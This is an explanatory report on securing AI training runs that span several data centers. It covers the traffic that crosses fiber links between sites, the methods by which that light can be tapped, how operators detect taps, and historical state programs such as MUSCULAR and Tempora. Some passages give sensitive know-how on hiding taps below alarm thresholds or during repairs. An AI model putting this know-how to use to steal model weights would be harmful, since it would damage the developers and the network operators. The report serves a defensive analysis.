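# Network security of AI training runs that span several data centers

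## How one training run is spread over several data centers

Some AI developers now train a single model in several data centers at once. Each data center, or *site*, does part of the computation, and the sites exchange results over optical fiber throughout the run. The fiber route and equipment between two sites form an *inter-site link*. The data the sites exchange to keep the run consistent is called *synchronization traffic*. Depending on the training method, this traffic consists of the model itself, changes to the model, or intermediate results. Securing the run therefore means protecting the traffic and every place it passes through, as well as the sites themselves.

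### One training step

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers called *weights* (most of the literature calls them parameters), so anyone who copies the list has the model. The list ranges from a few billion numbers in small models to trillions in the largest.

Training starts from more or less random weights and improves them in small steps. In each step the machines run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted that text, and compute the *gradient*, which holds one small number for every weight and shows how to change that weight to make the error smaller. Then they apply it:

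new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small factor that keeps each step small. In practice, optimizers such as AdamW also store running averages of past gradients. These averages take up about twice as much space as the weights. A big run repeats the step hundreds of thousands or millions of times.

Training uses accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). A large model does not fit into the memory of one accelerator, so engineers divide it over many. Some ways of dividing it work over long distances, but others, such as splitting a single matrix multiplication among several chips, require the chips to exchange data many times within one training step and only work well over the short, fast cables inside a building.

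### Why a run outgrows its site

Developers spread training runs over several data centers mainly because the electricity available at any one site is limited. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* projects training clusters of 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce. Epoch AI found about 800 megawatts of spare gas-plant capacity at the best single location. Requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts to the grid were taking over 55 months. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) lists cooling as another constraint. Microsoft cites land and power as its reasons for building its second large training site in Atlanta rather than near the first in Wisconsin.

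Developers still prefer to keep a training run in one place, because every long link can fail and complicates the software. Epoch AI expects companies to build single campuses as large as they can and to join distant ones only when they have no other option. Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, fits that expectation. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several neighboring buildings that work as a single machine, and Meta trained its Muse models on the cluster's first phase. But Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) explains that the company's planned GPU clusters no longer fit on an existing campus, even with the undeveloped land next to it, and that the company now searches outward from the campus for sites close enough to keep delays tolerable.

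### What crosses the link

**Data parallelism** is the simplest arrangement. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own portion of the batch. At the end of each step, the sites exchange gradients, average them, and apply the same change. This keeps the copies identical, as *Agora* (2026) notes in its account of synchronous training. The gradient has one entry per weight, so the *update* (whatever a site sends to change the shared model) is about as large as the model. For a model of 340 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 680 gigabytes per step.

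Engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA reduced the traffic between sites with a three-stage exchange. First, the machines within each site add up their gradients so that each machine holds the site's total for one slice. Then each machine swaps its total with its counterpart at the other site, and each adds the two together. Finally, the machines within each site share the results with each other. The link between sites therefore carries only one gradient per site, no matter how many GPUs produced it.

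Even so, the demand for bandwidth can be enormous. Epoch AI analyzed the extreme case of a model with 72 trillion weights, trained at 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber. The run has 1.8 million steps, each with just under five seconds of computation. To add no more than 5% to the training time, the exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second. Light covers the whole route in 24 milliseconds, so the main constraint is bandwidth. Sending the data in time takes about 6 petabits per second (Pbps, a million gigabits) between each pair of neighboring sites. The transatlantic cable MAREA carries 200 terabits per second (Tbps), a thirtieth as much. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that the network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

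With **sharding**, each machine saves memory by storing only a slice of the weights and fetching the missing slices from other machines just before it needs them. If the slices of one copy are at different sites, the weights themselves cross the link between sites in every step. This would be slow, so developers have a good reason to avoid it even apart from security. NVIDIA shards the optimizer's data within each data center and keeps a full replica at every site. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with sharding inside each site and looser coordination between sites.

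In **pipeline parallelism**, each site holds some of the model's layers. With two sites, the first runs a batch through its layers and sends the intermediate results to the second, which runs them through the remaining layers and later sends back error signals. The weights can stay at their own sites. The amount of data sent between sites depends on how much text is in the batch and how wide the layers are, so it does not grow directly with the number of weights. NVIDIA considers pipeline and data parallelism the two methods that suit long links.

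**Low-communication training** attacks the frequency of the exchange. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind whose name is short for distributed low-communication, every site trains by itself for a number of steps, *H*, and only then compares notes with the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, set out the procedure. Each site subtracts its present weights from the weights it had at the last exchange. The average of these differences over all sites serves as a kind of gradient:

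Δ = average over sites of (weights at the last exchange − weights now)

A second, "outer" optimizer then applies Δ to the weights from the last exchange. It carries momentum from earlier rounds, which works much better than plain averaging. All sites continue training from the result. Total traffic falls by a factor of *H*, but each exchange sends its data in one large burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, therefore divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them in turn.

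Both of those versions make every site wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes the wait. Groups of accelerators, called learners, train at their own pace while a central program, the syncer, collects a fragment of the weights from whichever learners are ready, works out the combined change and sends the new fragment back. The team's experiments divided the model into 24 fragments and synced each one every 24 steps. The exchange therefore still covers the entire model every minute or two, if a step takes a few seconds, so the term "low communication" can mislead.

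The syncer has one part for each learner, and the location of that part affects what an eavesdropper on the long link could capture. Only the changes need to travel between sites if the part runs next to its learner, but pieces of the weights do if it runs elsewhere. A learner that joins late or has failed for a while gets a full copy of the weights and optimizer data from another learner, which may be far away.

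According to Google's announcement of the method, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 gigabits per second (Gbps) of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism. These figures come from a simulation, as Douillard (2026) notes under the chart in *Decoupled DiLoCo*. In the paper, the simulation assumes a model of 5 billion weights, eight data centers, one second of computation per step, and accelerators that spend 95% of their time computing. The lower figure also assumes that the sites compress their changes from 16 bits per number to 4. Without compression it is 3.3 Gbps, so compression accounts for a factor of about four. The remaining factor of 60 comes from synchronizing each fragment less often and from sending data while the accelerators keep computing, which gives each transfer more time to finish.

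Decoupled DiLoCo hardly reduced model quality in Google's tests. At 9 billion weights, the largest size compared, it averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks against 67.8 for data parallelism, and 55.3 against 56.2 on image benchmarks. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a worse result from a smaller project, a DiLoCo run over three supercomputers. With an exchange every 1,000 steps, the run spent just 6% of its time on communication, but after 20,000 steps its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training in one place. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so outsiders don't know how well the method works at the frontier.

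**Reinforcement learning** sends the most valuable data, the model's complete weights. In this later phase of training, the model writes answers to problems, a grader scores them, and the training machines adjust the weights to favor what scored well. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing the answers can take more than 90% of the time, so developers assign this work to extra GPUs, sometimes in another data center with suitable chips free. After every training step, typically every few minutes to tens of minutes, the training machines send those GPUs a complete copy of the updated weights, which can be several terabytes for a large model.

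Ye and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, tested this between two data centers with a model of 9 billion weights and 200 Gbps per machine. With the older method, each of the four groups of GPUs generating answers fetched its own copy of the model over the long link and sat idle for 7.8 seconds. Their system sends one copy across and duplicates it at the far end, which shortened the whole step from 68 seconds to 60, so a complete, usable copy of the model left the building about once a minute. The test was small, but ByteDance uses the system in production.

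### Runs and links that companies have described

NVIDIA's test is the best documented. Its engineers trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data center in Chicago and then with half of the GPUs in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal's round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds. The split run kept over 96% of the single-site speed because the software broke the data exchange into chunks and sent them during computation. The demonstration used a modest number of GPUs by today's standards, and NVIDIA did not report the link's bandwidth.

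Microsoft has built on a larger scale but published less about performance. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta share a dedicated network that the company calls its AI WAN (wide area network). The Atlanta site opened in October 2025. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* explains that the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of one facility, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that supports a single job, with OpenAI among the intended users. Neither document names a model trained across both sites. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, spoke of the need to train across regions but added that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Fairwater is therefore safer to cite as capacity for multi-site runs than as proof that one has taken place. The two sites are roughly 1,000 km apart in a straight line,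 so a round trip through fiber takes at least about 10 milliseconds.

When OpenAI staff launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, they said they had pre-trained it in several data centers at once, but not how far apart these were. According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 across several data center buildings, but these were close together. Google researchers have trained a smaller model, with 12 billion weights, over greater distances. They used Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners in four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 Gbps, which is about what existing internet links between data centers can provide. Douillard says this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization, but the paper calls the comparison somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved the bandwidth that a conventional run would need.

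By October 2026 a customer could buy such a setup. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that the cloud company WhiteFiber offers a service that presents GPUs in two data centers as one cluster. The data centers belong to the operator QTS, and the carrier Zayo provides the twelve strands of fiber between them. The performance figures come from *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) by WEKA, WhiteFiber's storage supplier. Network researchers already treat the practice as normal. Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at NVIDIA, write in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* that training on tens of thousands of GPUs now spans several data centers.

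A dash in the table means the figure is not in the company's own account. The last row, from Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), covers the network layer that connects regions of its clusters.

| Sites | Distance | Round trip | Bandwidth | Training disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago and Ashburn (NVIDIA) | about 1,000 km | 21 ms | – | test run, 340 billion weights |
| Wisconsin and Atlanta (Microsoft) | – | – | – | no named model |
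| Four US regions (Douillard) | – | – | 2–5 Gbps | research run, 12 billion weights |
| Two QTS data centers (WEKA) | 83 km | 0.9 ms | 136 Tbps | no named model |
| Pairs of regions (Meta) | – | – | 16–48 Pbps | no named model |

The bandwidth a run needs between data centers varies by a factor of millions. At the low end, the run can share ordinary connections with other traffic, but at the high end the owner has to lay new cable.

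### From the accelerator to the far site

A block of gradients leaves the accelerator's memory through a network card. In the Fairwater buildings, each GPU has 800 Gbps for this. The data then passes through the site's internal switches to larger ones that connect the site to the outside. Meta gives these outward-facing switches deep buffers, which are large memories for data waiting to be sent, because a request to slow down arrives late on a long link. Scazzariello and colleagues studied collisions between traffic from a remote site and local traffic at the destination. The sender takes several milliseconds to react, and by then the switches have dropped large amounts of data. Storing the overflow inside the destination data center, in buffers separate from the switches, shortened a training step by up to 14% in their experiments.

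At the edge of the site, a *transceiver*, a plug-in module with a laser, turns the electrical signal into light. Meta uses one type for distances up to 3 km and another for up to 10 km. For longer distances it uses dense wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends 64 signals, each in a slightly different color of light, over the same pair of fibers. At 800 Gbps per signal, one pair carries 51.2 Tbps. Epoch AI's hypothetical 6 Pbps would need about 120 such pairs, and 48 Pbps, the top of Meta's range, would need more than 900.

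The operator may own the fiber or lease it as *dark fiber*, which comes without transmission equipment, so the operator supplies its own. WhiteFiber leases dark fiber. An operator can instead buy capacity on a *lit service*, where a carrier runs the transmission equipment. Microsoft assembled 120,000 miles of fiber for its AI network by building some from scratch and converting other stretches it had acquired years earlier.

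Light fades as it travels through fiber. Equipment at the two ends can make up for this over moderate distances, but past about 150 km Meta's design needs amplifiers along the way. These sit in buildings, often called huts, that need power and become quite large when there are many fibers to amplify. Meta's first links of this kind were short enough not to need amplifiers, but a route like Chicago to Ashburn is too long to work without them.

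Such routes also tend to be longer than they look on a map. Light in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a round trip between sites 1,000 km apart should take about 10 milliseconds, but NVIDIA measured 21. Epoch AI allows only about 28 microseconds for the switches at each site. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from extra cable, which would make the actual path around 2,000 km each way. At the far end, another transceiver turns the light back into electrical signals, and the data passes through the switches to the accelerators.

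### On land and under the sea

The dedicated links that companies have described for single training runs are all on land, though participants in volunteer training over the open internet can be on different continents. An ocean cable has too little bandwidth for ordinary data parallelism at the largest scale. DiLoCo makes this less of an obstacle, because the few gigabits per second it needs would take up a tiny fraction of the capacity of a cable like MAREA, but no company has announced a training run that uses an ocean cable.

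Other AI-related traffic travels through undersea cables. Meta presents its new transoceanic cables as a way to give people around the world access to its AI. The software company ZenML's summary of a Meta talk describes a backbone of land and subsea routes that joins more than 25 data centers. A company that wants to run its model in an overseas data center has to get the weights there, most obviously over the network. Training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during a run, can take the same route. A finished model is worth at least as much to a thief as one still in training, so undersea routes matter for security even if no training run ever spans an ocean.

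An attacker who gains access to a link, or to the equipment at either end, can copy traffic to obtain the weights or material that helps reconstruct them. The attacker can also alter updates in transit, so that the sites train a different model from the one the developer intended, or interrupt the run simply by cutting the cable. If all sites must finish each step together, one severed link can leave accelerators idle at every site, while a decoupled run can continue with the learners it still has.

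## How light is intercepted from optical fiber on land and under the sea

To copy synchronization traffic, an attacker has to reach either the light in the fiber or the equipment that sends, amplifies and receives it. A small share of the light is enough, because an amplifier can strengthen the copy while the rest continues to the far site. The operator's chance of noticing depends mainly on how much light the attacker diverts.

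### How light gets out of a fiber

An optical fiber has a thin glass core inside a second layer of glass with a slightly lower refractive index, so light travels a little faster in the outer layer. Light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects completely back into the core. Ingenia's *Hollowing out a future in fibre optics* describes this effect, total internal reflection, which keeps light in the core along the whole fiber.

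In a sharp bend, some of the light meets the boundary too steeply and escapes through the side. Maintenance crews use this on purpose. A *clip-on coupler* bends a fiber and gathers part of the escaping light, so a technician can check the line without cutting it, and an eavesdropper can use the same device. Engineers measure what it costs the line in decibels (dB):

loss in dB = −10 × log₁₀(share of the light that gets through)

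A loss of 3 dB leaves half of the light, and a loss of 0.3 dB leaves 93%.

Commercial couplers remove far more light from a fiber than they detect. Karlsson, Lin and colleagues tested one on G.652, the standard fiber for outdoor routes, in *Eavesdropping G.652 vs. G.657 fibres* (2022). At 1550 nanometers, a typical wavelength for long links, the coupler removed 5.2 dB, or 70% of the light, and its detector caught only about 1% of what escaped. At 1310 nanometers the loss was 2.2 dB. *The Threat of Optical Transmission* reports losses of up to 7 dB for typical commercial devices.

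A better device would be much harder to notice. Karlsson and colleagues calculated how far along a 40 km link in the Swedish defense network an eavesdropper could read a 10 Gbps signal. The commercial coupler would work up to 15 km from the sender. A hypothetical device that added 1 dB of loss to the line and caught 1.5% of the escaping light would work along the whole route, and one that added only 0.2 dB would work for the first 21 km. An eavesdropper would need a much cleaner copy to read the 800 Gbps signals on new AI links, so the distances for those signals are probably shorter.

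It is unclear whether bend-resistant fiber (G.657) makes tapping harder. Karlsson and colleagues argue that it makes tapping easier, because an eavesdropper can bend it more sharply for the same loss, and a sharper bend concentrates the escaping light. But the share of escaping light that their commercial coupler caught was about a thousand times smaller with G.657 than with standard fiber, so their argument depends on the eavesdropper having a better collector. Spurny, Munster and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Layer Components Security Risks in Optical Fiber Infrastructures*, recommend G.657 wherever outsiders can easily reach the fiber. They regard bend tapping as mostly a laboratory attack, because the attacker must strip off every protective layer without breaking the glass.

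They worry more about *splitters*, small passive components that send a fixed share of the light down a second fiber. A splitter that diverts 1% should reduce the signal on the main line by only 0.04 dB. The lowest loss they measured was about 0.3 dB, and a dirty connector alone can cause that much. Someone has to open the line to insert a splitter, which interrupts traffic for a few seconds, but an outage with another cause can hide the interruption.

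A third method is to use the monitoring ports on many amplifiers and switches, which give technicians a copy of the signal or the data. Using an existing port takes no additional light from the line.

### Where along the route

The table compares the places where an attacker could do this. Its entries are judgments from the obstacles involved, not measurements.

| Access point | Main obstacle for an outsider | What the operator might notice |
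|---|---|---|
| Manhole | finding the right fiber among hundreds | vibration, extra loss |
| Buried cable | digging, then the same search | digging, extra loss |
| Amplifier hut | locks and alarms | a door alarm, perhaps a short outage |
| Carrier building | guards and staff, or the carrier's computer security | often nothing |
| Landing station | as in a carrier building, usually with tighter security | often nothing |
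| Seabed | depth, electric power in the cable, getting the data out | an outage or a power fault |

A manhole is probably the easiest target for a criminal without inside help. A state that can compel or hack the carrier would find the carrier's buildings easier, because the connectors there are labeled and it doesn't have to search a cable for the right fiber. Amplifier huts fall between the two. If the fiber between Chicago and Ashburn runs for about 2,000 km, it passes through a dozen or more huts, most of them probably unstaffed.

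Fiber is hardest to tap on the seabed. *Subsea Cables* (Bafoutsou, Papaphilippou and Dekker, 2023), a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, calls a tap there "highly unlikely" for several reasons. The attacker would have to cut the fibers, which sets off alarms, and then work on them in a dry enclosure. The tap needs electricity, but drawing it from the cable would disturb the supply to the amplifiers. Getting the data home could take another large cable. Modern signals can be read only with a laser tuned to the right frequency, although this is a weak obstacle for a state that can buy the same receivers as the operator.

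Alarms are less likely to expose a tap installed during a repair, because the operator already expects an outage. TeleGeography, a telecom research firm, counts about four cable faults a week worldwide. To fix even a partly damaged cable, a repair ship usually cuts it in two, lifts both ends aboard and splices in a new section, which gives the crew access to the open fibers. A hostile crew would still have to power the tap and get the data out. Hertie School's *Security Tech Brief Subsea Cables* also describes tapping on the seabed as possible but of uncertain feasibility, and tapping on land as easier.

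### How much light there is to sort

At Meta's rate of 51.2 Tbps, a single pair of fibers carries 6.4 terabytes every second, or over 500 petabytes a day. An eavesdropper who wants everything from one of the largest links has to tap hundreds of fibers, separate the wavelengths in each, decode each wavelength with a suitable receiver, and store or forward the result. Network equipment may also spread a single gradient over many wavelengths and fibers, so a tap on one fiber could yield only scattered pieces of it.

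Vice's *Undersea Cable Surveillance Is Easy, It's Just a Matter of Money*, for which the security expert Anton Kapela discussed the necessary hardware, treats interception as a question of budget. The budget would be enormous for public internet cables, because the useful messages are mixed with everything else people send. A dedicated training link requires less sorting, because nearly all of its traffic belongs to the target. A complete copy of a model the size of NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B would cross one fiber pair running at full capacity in about a tenth of a second. Anyone who can capture all the pieces can store them on a few ordinary disks.

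### What states are known to have done

The most famous seabed tap was on a copper cable. In Operation Ivy Bells, which began in 1971, the US Navy, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) tapped a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk. Divers from a submarine placed a recorder around the cable, where it picked up the signals' electromagnetic field without piercing the insulation, and later crews returned for the tapes. Most details of the diving come from journalists and former crew members. Ronald Pelton, a former NSA analyst, sold the secret to the Soviet Union in 1980 and was convicted of espionage in 1986. The same method would not work on fiber, because light in glass produces no comparable field outside the cable.

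The only accounts of seabed taps on fiber are press reports. The Associated Press reported in 2005 that the submarine USS Jimmy Carter could carry technicians to the seafloor to tap fiber cables. Domino Theory's *Cable Wars* retells the story but presents it as doubtful, because the operator would notice the long interruption while divers cut and rejoined the fibers.

Documents and court records show much more about access on land than under the sea. In 2006, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave a sworn statement and internal company papers to the court in *Hepting v. AT&T*. They describe splitters in an AT&T building in San Francisco that copied the light on links to other networks and sent the copies to a locked room, Room 641A. A 2008 law gave carriers immunity, which ended the suit. In a later case, *Jewel v. NSA*, a judge found that Klein could not establish from personal knowledge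 what the room was for. The equipment in the room is therefore less well documented than the splitters. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government body, confirmed that the NSA collects traffic from the internet backbone by compelling the companies that run it to help.

Tempora was a program of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The *Guardian* revealed it in June 2013, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. According to the newspaper, GCHQ had attached probes to more than 200 fiber links, kept content for three days and metadata for thirty, and could process at least 46 links at a time. Each link carried 10 Gbps, so 46 links carried 460 Gbps, little more than half the capacity of a single wavelength on Meta's new routes. Intelligence agencies and network operators both have faster equipment now, but the comparison shows how selective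 GCHQ had to be in what it collected.

Tempora's access was legal within British territory, according to the German broadcaster DW, because network operators have to open certain connection points to the authorities. Before the European Court of Human Rights, the British government acknowledged bulk interception but neither confirmed nor denied the program's name. In 2021 the court found that the rules for bulk interception had lacked adequate safeguards.

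The Danish case relies more on press reports. In May 2021, the broadcaster DR and partners in other countries reported that the NSA had used a joint cable-tapping arrangement with Denmark's military intelligence service to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway. They based this on unnamed sources who described a secret internal review. The Danish government did not confirm the details, and a commission of judges later found no grounds to criticize the Danish service. The commission published little of its reasoning, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the reporting it examined.

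In all of these fiber programs, the agencies obtained their copies on land through a company or an allied service. The same seems true of MUSCULAR, the NSA and GCHQ program that copied traffic between Google's own data centers and between Yahoo's.

### What Russia and China can do

Most reports about Russia concern surveying and sabotage. The navy-like directorate GUGI, which answers directly to the defense ministry, operates deep-sea submarines and survey ships. Langford (2026), in *Russian vessels mapping UK undersea cables*, summarizes an August 2026 US Congressional Research Service report that lists reconnaissance and intelligence collection as GUGI's main missions and judges that it may be able to cut or disable cables. In *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026), a Reuters story republished by MarineLink, two anonymous Western officials describe GUGI submersibles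 practicing near Svalbard with a device that disables cables without leaving traces. Tom's Hardware's *17 Russian trawlers logged mapping undersea cables connecting the US and Europe* counts more than 500 incidents of Russian vessels loitering over cables in under five years. A map of the cables would help someone tap them as well as cut them, but none of these reports documents a tap on fiber.

American officials' concerns about China are chiefly about companies that build, own or repair cables. According to The Cipher Brief, three U.S. House committee chairs asked Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon how exposed their cables were to Chinese firms. A Senate Commerce Committee document mentions suspicious Chinese activity near Asia-Pacific cables. The public evidence is thin here too. The TeleGeography author lacked the data to tell whether HMN Tech, the Chinese cable builder that the U.S.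 government has worked to keep out of the market, was a serious threat.

China's best-documented way of intercepting traffic is to break into carriers' networks rather than tap fiber. In 2024, US agencies announced that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for China, had broken into several American carriers. A 2025 joint advisory by the United States and its allies described how Chinese state hackers took over carriers' routers and used functions that copy traffic. For a training link on land that crosses a carrier's equipment, this kind of break-in is a more realistic danger than cable tapping by submarine.

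### How operators look for taps

The simplest alarm measures the power of the arriving light. Operators set its threshold to allow for aging parts, imperfect connectors and repairs, and Karlsson and colleagues point out that an alarm on a link with a 3 dB margin will probably miss any tap that causes a smaller loss. They add that a tighter threshold may produce frequent false alarms, but give no rate. Spurny and colleagues suggest investigating any change above 0.3 dB, because ordinary handling shifts the loss by about 0.1 dB. They also suggest treating a short unexplained outage followed by a slight rise in loss as a warning sign. The best splitters in their tests caused a loss right at the 0.3 dB limit. On long routes, operators also have to check the power at every amplifier hut, because amplifiers can compensate for a tap's loss before the signal reaches the far end.

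*Reflectometry* can show where a disturbance is. An instrument sends short pulses into the fiber and times the faint light that the glass scatters back. It finds breaks easily but has trouble with gentle bends. In *Eavesdropper localization for quantum and classical channels via nonlinear scattering*, Popp, Sedlmeir and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial high-resolution reflectometer on bends that removed 1, 5 and 10% of the light. They detected none of the bends, even after averaging ten measurements, nor did they detect splitters that removed the same shares.

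Popp and colleagues then used a more sensitive method. They sent light in from both ends to create a tiny sound wave at one chosen spot, and moved that spot along the fiber. This located a 1% bend and a 1% splitter to within centimeters. It also revealed a 6 cm piece of another manufacturer's fiber, so an operator could record a fingerprint of a route and check the route against it after every repair. But the test fibers were only a few meters long, and the team expects a range of several kilometers, far less than the distance between most amplifiers. *Quantum Information-Theoretic Analysis of Optical Fiber Sensing via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering* (2026) calculates how precisely the same physical effect could measure a tap's strength. In theory, a detector that counts single photons comes close to the limit of precision when the light is very weak, but no field trial has tested this.

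Polarization monitoring may be the cheapest option, since the receivers on modern long links already measure the direction in which the light wave oscillates, and touching or bending a fiber changes that direction. In *Variational Autoencoder Domain Adaptation for Cross-System Generalization in ML-Based SOP Monitoring*, Sadighi, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) trained software to tell whether a fiber was undisturbed, tapped or being gently bent. Earlier systems of this kind had reached 98.57% accuracy on a 0.3 km link and 92.26% on a 21 km link. When the team moved one from the 21 km link to a working 63 km network in Dublin, accuracy fell to 9.08%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Training part of the software on data from both links raised accuracy to 95.3% for the move to Dublin and 73.5% for the reverse.

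These accuracies don't measure how often the software would raise false alarms. It checks the fiber every quarter second, about 346,000 times a day. If it mistook 1% of quiet intervals for a tap, it would raise roughly 3,500 false alarms a day on one link, unless the operator required many suspicious intervals in a row before an alarm. The data for each type of event also came from a single 20-minute recording per link, so the software may partly have learned to recognize the recording rather than the event.

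Acoustic sensing turns the fiber into a long row of vibration detectors. It can reveal digging or an opened manhole before anyone touches the fiber, and Portugal's telecom regulator is investigating its use on subsea cables. But traffic and authorized roadworks also cause vibrations, and the method can't detect a splitter that is already in place, because it causes no vibrations.

The largest gap in detection is inside carriers' buildings. A router can copy data without changing the light in the fiber, and a splitter installed during scheduled maintenance becomes part of the normal reading. A developer who leases dark fiber can measure the loss between its two ends, but on a lit service the carrier regenerates the signal, so the developer can't. This is a strong reason to encrypt the traffic before it leaves the site. Insiders such as Klein and Snowden exposed most of the known taps on fiber.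 *Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Optical Fiber Monitoring* (2022) does mention an eavesdropping device discovered on Verizon's network in 2003, apparently meant to obtain a mutual fund company's results early, but it repeats this from an older source.

### Is hollow-core fiber harder to tap?

Some operators are adopting *hollow-core fiber*, which guides light through air instead of glass. Its main attraction is that light travels 47% faster in it. When Microsoft (2022) bought the manufacturer Lumenisity, it also advertised "enhanced security and intrusion detection", which it attributed to the fiber's inner structure. The physics supports only part of this claim.

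*Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026) describes how thin-walled glass tubes surround the air core and, at the right wavelengths, reflect almost all of the light back into it. A clip-on coupler made for solid glass fiber would probably perform badly on this structure. But hollow-core fiber, like solid fiber, leaks light in tight bends. *Analytical formulation for the bend-loss in single-ring hollow-core photonic crystal fibers* (2016) finds that losses climb steeply near a critical radius, to around 10 dB per meter. Newer designs lose less light when bent. The simulations in *All-fiber highly efficient delivery of 2 kW laser* (2025) put the bend loss below 0.001 dB per kilometer for any radius above 5 cm, but this does not cover the sharper bends that an eavesdropper would use.

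The claim that hollow-core fiber improves intrusion detection is harder to accept as a general rule. Reflectometers measure light scattered back along the fiber, and air scatters far less than glass, so a standard instrument receives a weaker signal. The sound-wave method of Popp and colleagues also needs a glass core. An operator would need instruments suited to hollow-core fiber before it could detect intruders better than before.

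Hollow-core fiber also needs adapters to connect to ordinary fiber, because its beam is about twice as wide. Wherever an amplifier or switch uses conventional parts, the light returns to solid glass, where an attacker in an amplifier hut or a carrier's building can copy it as easily as on any other route.

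## The tapping of Google's and Yahoo's links between data centers

MUSCULAR is the one well-documented case of governments copying private traffic between a technology company's data centers. From 2009, GCHQ and the NSA took data from Google's and Yahoo's fiber links without either company's knowledge. The evidence comes mainly from NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which show fairly well what the agencies collected, but not exactly where the tap was or which carrier made it possible.

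### What the *Washington Post* published

Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani first reported the tapping in the *Washington Post* on 30 October 2013. The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post, by The Washington Post* reprints their story with the other articles that won the paper a prize in 2014. According to the story, the NSA and GCHQ copied entire data flows from the cables, and GCHQ held the copy in a buffer for three to five days. NSA tools then unpacked the special formats that Google and Yahoo used inside their networks. Filters discarded bulk material, such as the output of Google's web-indexing program, and searched the rest for *selectors*, which are search terms such as e-mail addresses. The NSA could contribute 100,000 selectors, more than twice the number it used in PRISM, a separate program in which American internet companies handed over data under a court-approved process.

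According to an internal accounting dated 9 January 2013, the operation had sent 181,280,466 new records to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade in the preceding 30 days, or about six million a day. Some records were metadata and others were text, audio or video, so the figure can't be converted into a number of people or messages. It was small by the agencies' standards. INCENSER, a related program at another British access point, produced about 14 billion records in the same period.

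On 4 November the *Post* released some NSA slides titled *The Cryptologic Provider of Intelligence from Global High-Capacity Telecommunications Systems*. According to the slides, MUSCULAR began in July 2009 and its "large international access" was in the United Kingdom. The first equipment could take in 10 Gbps, and an addition in May 2010 doubled that. The NSA and GCHQ worked together on what to search for, and GCHQ was due to take full control of the systems.

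The agencies sometimes collected more than they wanted. Yahoo occasionally moved whole e-mail archives, with years of messages and attachments, between data centers. *Google 'outraged' at NSA interception claims* (Irish Times, with reporting by the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*) mentions an internal proposal to stop collecting these archives, even though they passed through an access point that the NSA called "lucrative" in its notes.

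### Why the agencies could read the traffic

One NSA slide, titled "Google Cloud Exploitation", contains a hand-drawn sketch of the public internet and Google's cloud, with a front-end server between them. The server is labeled with a smiley face and a note that encryption is "added and removed here!" A user's e-mail reached this server encrypted. The server decrypted it, and it then traveled between Google's data centers unencrypted.

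The agencies therefore did not need to break any encryption, and none of the published documents suggests that they did. The digital rights group EFF took the sketch as a sign that the encryption worked, since whoever drew it seemed to assume that the encryption would be hard to remove and easier to bypass.

Google and Yahoo had concentrated on protecting their buildings. Google's had round-the-clock guards, heat-sensitive cameras and biometric checks. Both companies had reportedly bought or leased thousands of miles of fiber for their exclusive use, and insiders told the *Post* that the companies had good reason to consider these networks private. EFF also thought that the companies had probably left the links unencrypted for this reason. But Google's security executives suspected that governments could tap the cables, though they had no hard evidence that anyone was doing so, according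 to three anonymous sources in the *Irish Times* story.

The companies' unusual internal data formats only delayed an eavesdropper until someone wrote a decoder. The formats later helped expose the operation. Gellman told PBS NewsHour that the NSA had data in forms that Google and Yahoo used only on their private networks. This is the strongest evidence that the agencies had reached those networks and weren't just collecting ordinary internet traffic.

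### Why the NSA collected abroad

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 restricts surveillance that takes place on American soil or targets Americans. Copying whole data flows inside the United States would have been illegal. In 2011 John Bates, a judge on the court that supervises FISA surveillance, ruled against the NSA over similar but much smaller collection from cables in the United States.

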